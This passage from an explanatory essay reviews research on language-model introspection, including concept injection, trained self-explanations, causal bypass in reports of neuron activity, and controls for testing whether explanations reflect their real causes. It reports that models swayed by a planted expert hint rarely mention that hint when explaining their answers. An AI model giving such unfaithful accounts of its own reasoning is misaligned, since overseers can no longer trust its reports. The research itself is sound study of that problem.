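| Binder and colleagues | On its own behaviour | Yes, for short answers | The model worked out its answer and described it |
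| Song and colleagues (grammar) | None | Not found | The model knew what people consider grammatical |
| Song and colleagues (temperature) | None | Not found | The model judged the style of the sentence |
| Lindsey | None for this task | Yes, by design | The model detected that something was unusual |

To test the simpler account of Lindsey's result, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt. They told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. If the model could recognise a change to its activations, it should have distinguished this instruction from an injection.

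They couldn't use the Claude model that Lindsey had tested, so they used freely available models without training them for the task. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B roughly reproduced his pattern when the models could report only an injection or nothing. But both also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

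The two-answer version is a little unfair, since a model that has just read that it is obsessed with volcanoes has no accurate option. The three-answer version is more convincing. It still doesn't show that Claude was only detecting something odd, because Claude also had to name the concept, and it couldn't choose between "dust" and "poetry" from a general sense of oddness. That part of the result is disputed, however. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect an injection but can't identify its content.

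Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which researchers divide sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model, then ask the model to sort new sentences the same way. Models do this fairly well. But a simple classifier that saw only the input words, not how the model processed them, did as well or better, so the words alone were enough to explain the models' success. In a related version, the researchers scrambled the labels so that the groups no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

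They conclude that introspection in the strong sense remains unproven, not that models lack it. Most of the models studied are also small or date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Explanations that outgrow their lessons

If models rarely explain themselves well without help, developers could train them to do it. But training changes a model, so the model might learn to recite explanations that were correct for its earlier behaviour but may no longer be accurate.

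Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small, freely available model. They gave it multiple-choice questions containing a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. This is more useful than asking what the second letter of its answer would be, because it concerns the effect of a cause. They took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training.

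Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The model is then trained to predict that removing the hint would change the answer to B. By the end of training, however, it answers B in both cases. If it had only memorised its training examples, it would still predict a change.

The trained model had learned to explain itself from examples that were partly wrong about it. On new questions where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit stories, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request.

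Guo and colleagues even trained Qwen on explanations of how another model, Llama, behaved, although the two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of the examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, but only 69% were correct, compared with 88% when it was trained on explanations of its own behaviour. So a model can learn a way of explaining from another model and then use it to describe itself, as a convert can learn her congregation's language and use it to describe a real conviction.

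The effect depended on how the researchers trained the model. They penalised it for moving far from its original behaviour, and without this penalty its explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. In another experiment, they varied the share of training examples that matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched and disappeared at 60%.

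They also copied the model's activations from one question into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to depend on the same internal states.

But the question named the possible cause, as the guided questions about homes and films did, and the researchers trained each model on only one kind of task. A model could also succeed by working out how it would have answered without the hint. It would then correctly know the hint's effect, though not by monitoring itself in the strong sense.

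### Correct reports that bypass the cause

Training can also produce accurate reports for the wrong reason. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report simple internal signals, such as how active a single artificial neuron was at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B's reports closely matched the neuron's real activity on new text.

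The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. Suppose the neuron usually has a value of 3 at the word "hello", and they set it to 9. A model that reads the neuron should report 9. For many neurons, especially in the later layers, the reports barely changed. The models had evidently learned which values usually go with which words, so they could give the right value without using the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, and it is what Nisbett and Wilson suspected of the man at the party.

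The remedy follows the same logic as Macbeth's random tastes. During training, the researchers often replaced the neuron's value with a random one and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement, so the words were no longer a reliable guide to the value. After training, the reports matched the random values much better and lost little or no accuracy on natural ones. They also improved on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text.

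The ability didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. A developer would therefore have to know which signals mattered before training a model to report them, so the method wouldn't help find a cause that nobody has thought of. Tang and colleagues also accept that their models read a signal directly and don't need to represent their own state. The activity of one neuron is also very different from a reason for a choice.

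### What a transcript leaves open

When a model explains an ordinary answer, a reader has only the text, and Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that the text can't settle whether the explanation drew on the answer's actual cause. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, three of the four he tested named the expert in no more than 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. None of the four had been specially trained to explain itself.

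These omissions resemble those in the tests with planted hints, and there are two possible reasons for them. The model may have started from its answer and made up a plausible case for it, without using the expert's opinion. Or the opinion may have influenced what the model wrote, even though it never mentioned the expert. Collecting more explanations that leave the expert out wouldn't show which is right, because we would expect them in either case.

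Researchers therefore have to look at the computation that produces the explanation. Eftekharizadeh considers three kinds of evidence that they commonly offer, and proposes a control for each:

| Evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the effect | These parts matter for writing any text | Test other parts of similar general importance |
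| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would disturb it | Copy activations from a run in which the expert named a different option |
| A pattern in the activations reveals which option the expert named, and editing it changes the explanation | The model stores the information without using it, and any similar edit would have an effect | Edit a pattern found by the same method after shuffling the labels |

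The controls work like a placebo. What counts is how much larger the effect is than the control's:

*specific effect = change from the real edit − change from the control edit*

In Eftekharizadeh's strongest result, the activation pattern predicted the expert's option very well, and editing it clearly changed the explanation. But editing a scrambled version of the pattern produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so only the remaining 24% to 39% could be due to the expert's opinion. A control that matched only the general shape of the activations would not have revealed this.

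In the three models of his main analysis, none of the evidence held up against its control. That doesn't prove that the expert's opinion had no effect on their explanations, since it could have acted through a part of the network that he didn't test. A fourth model passed one test, but the real and control edits differed in size. Changing the expert's option in that test also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the explanation may have depended on that agreement rather than on the particular option.
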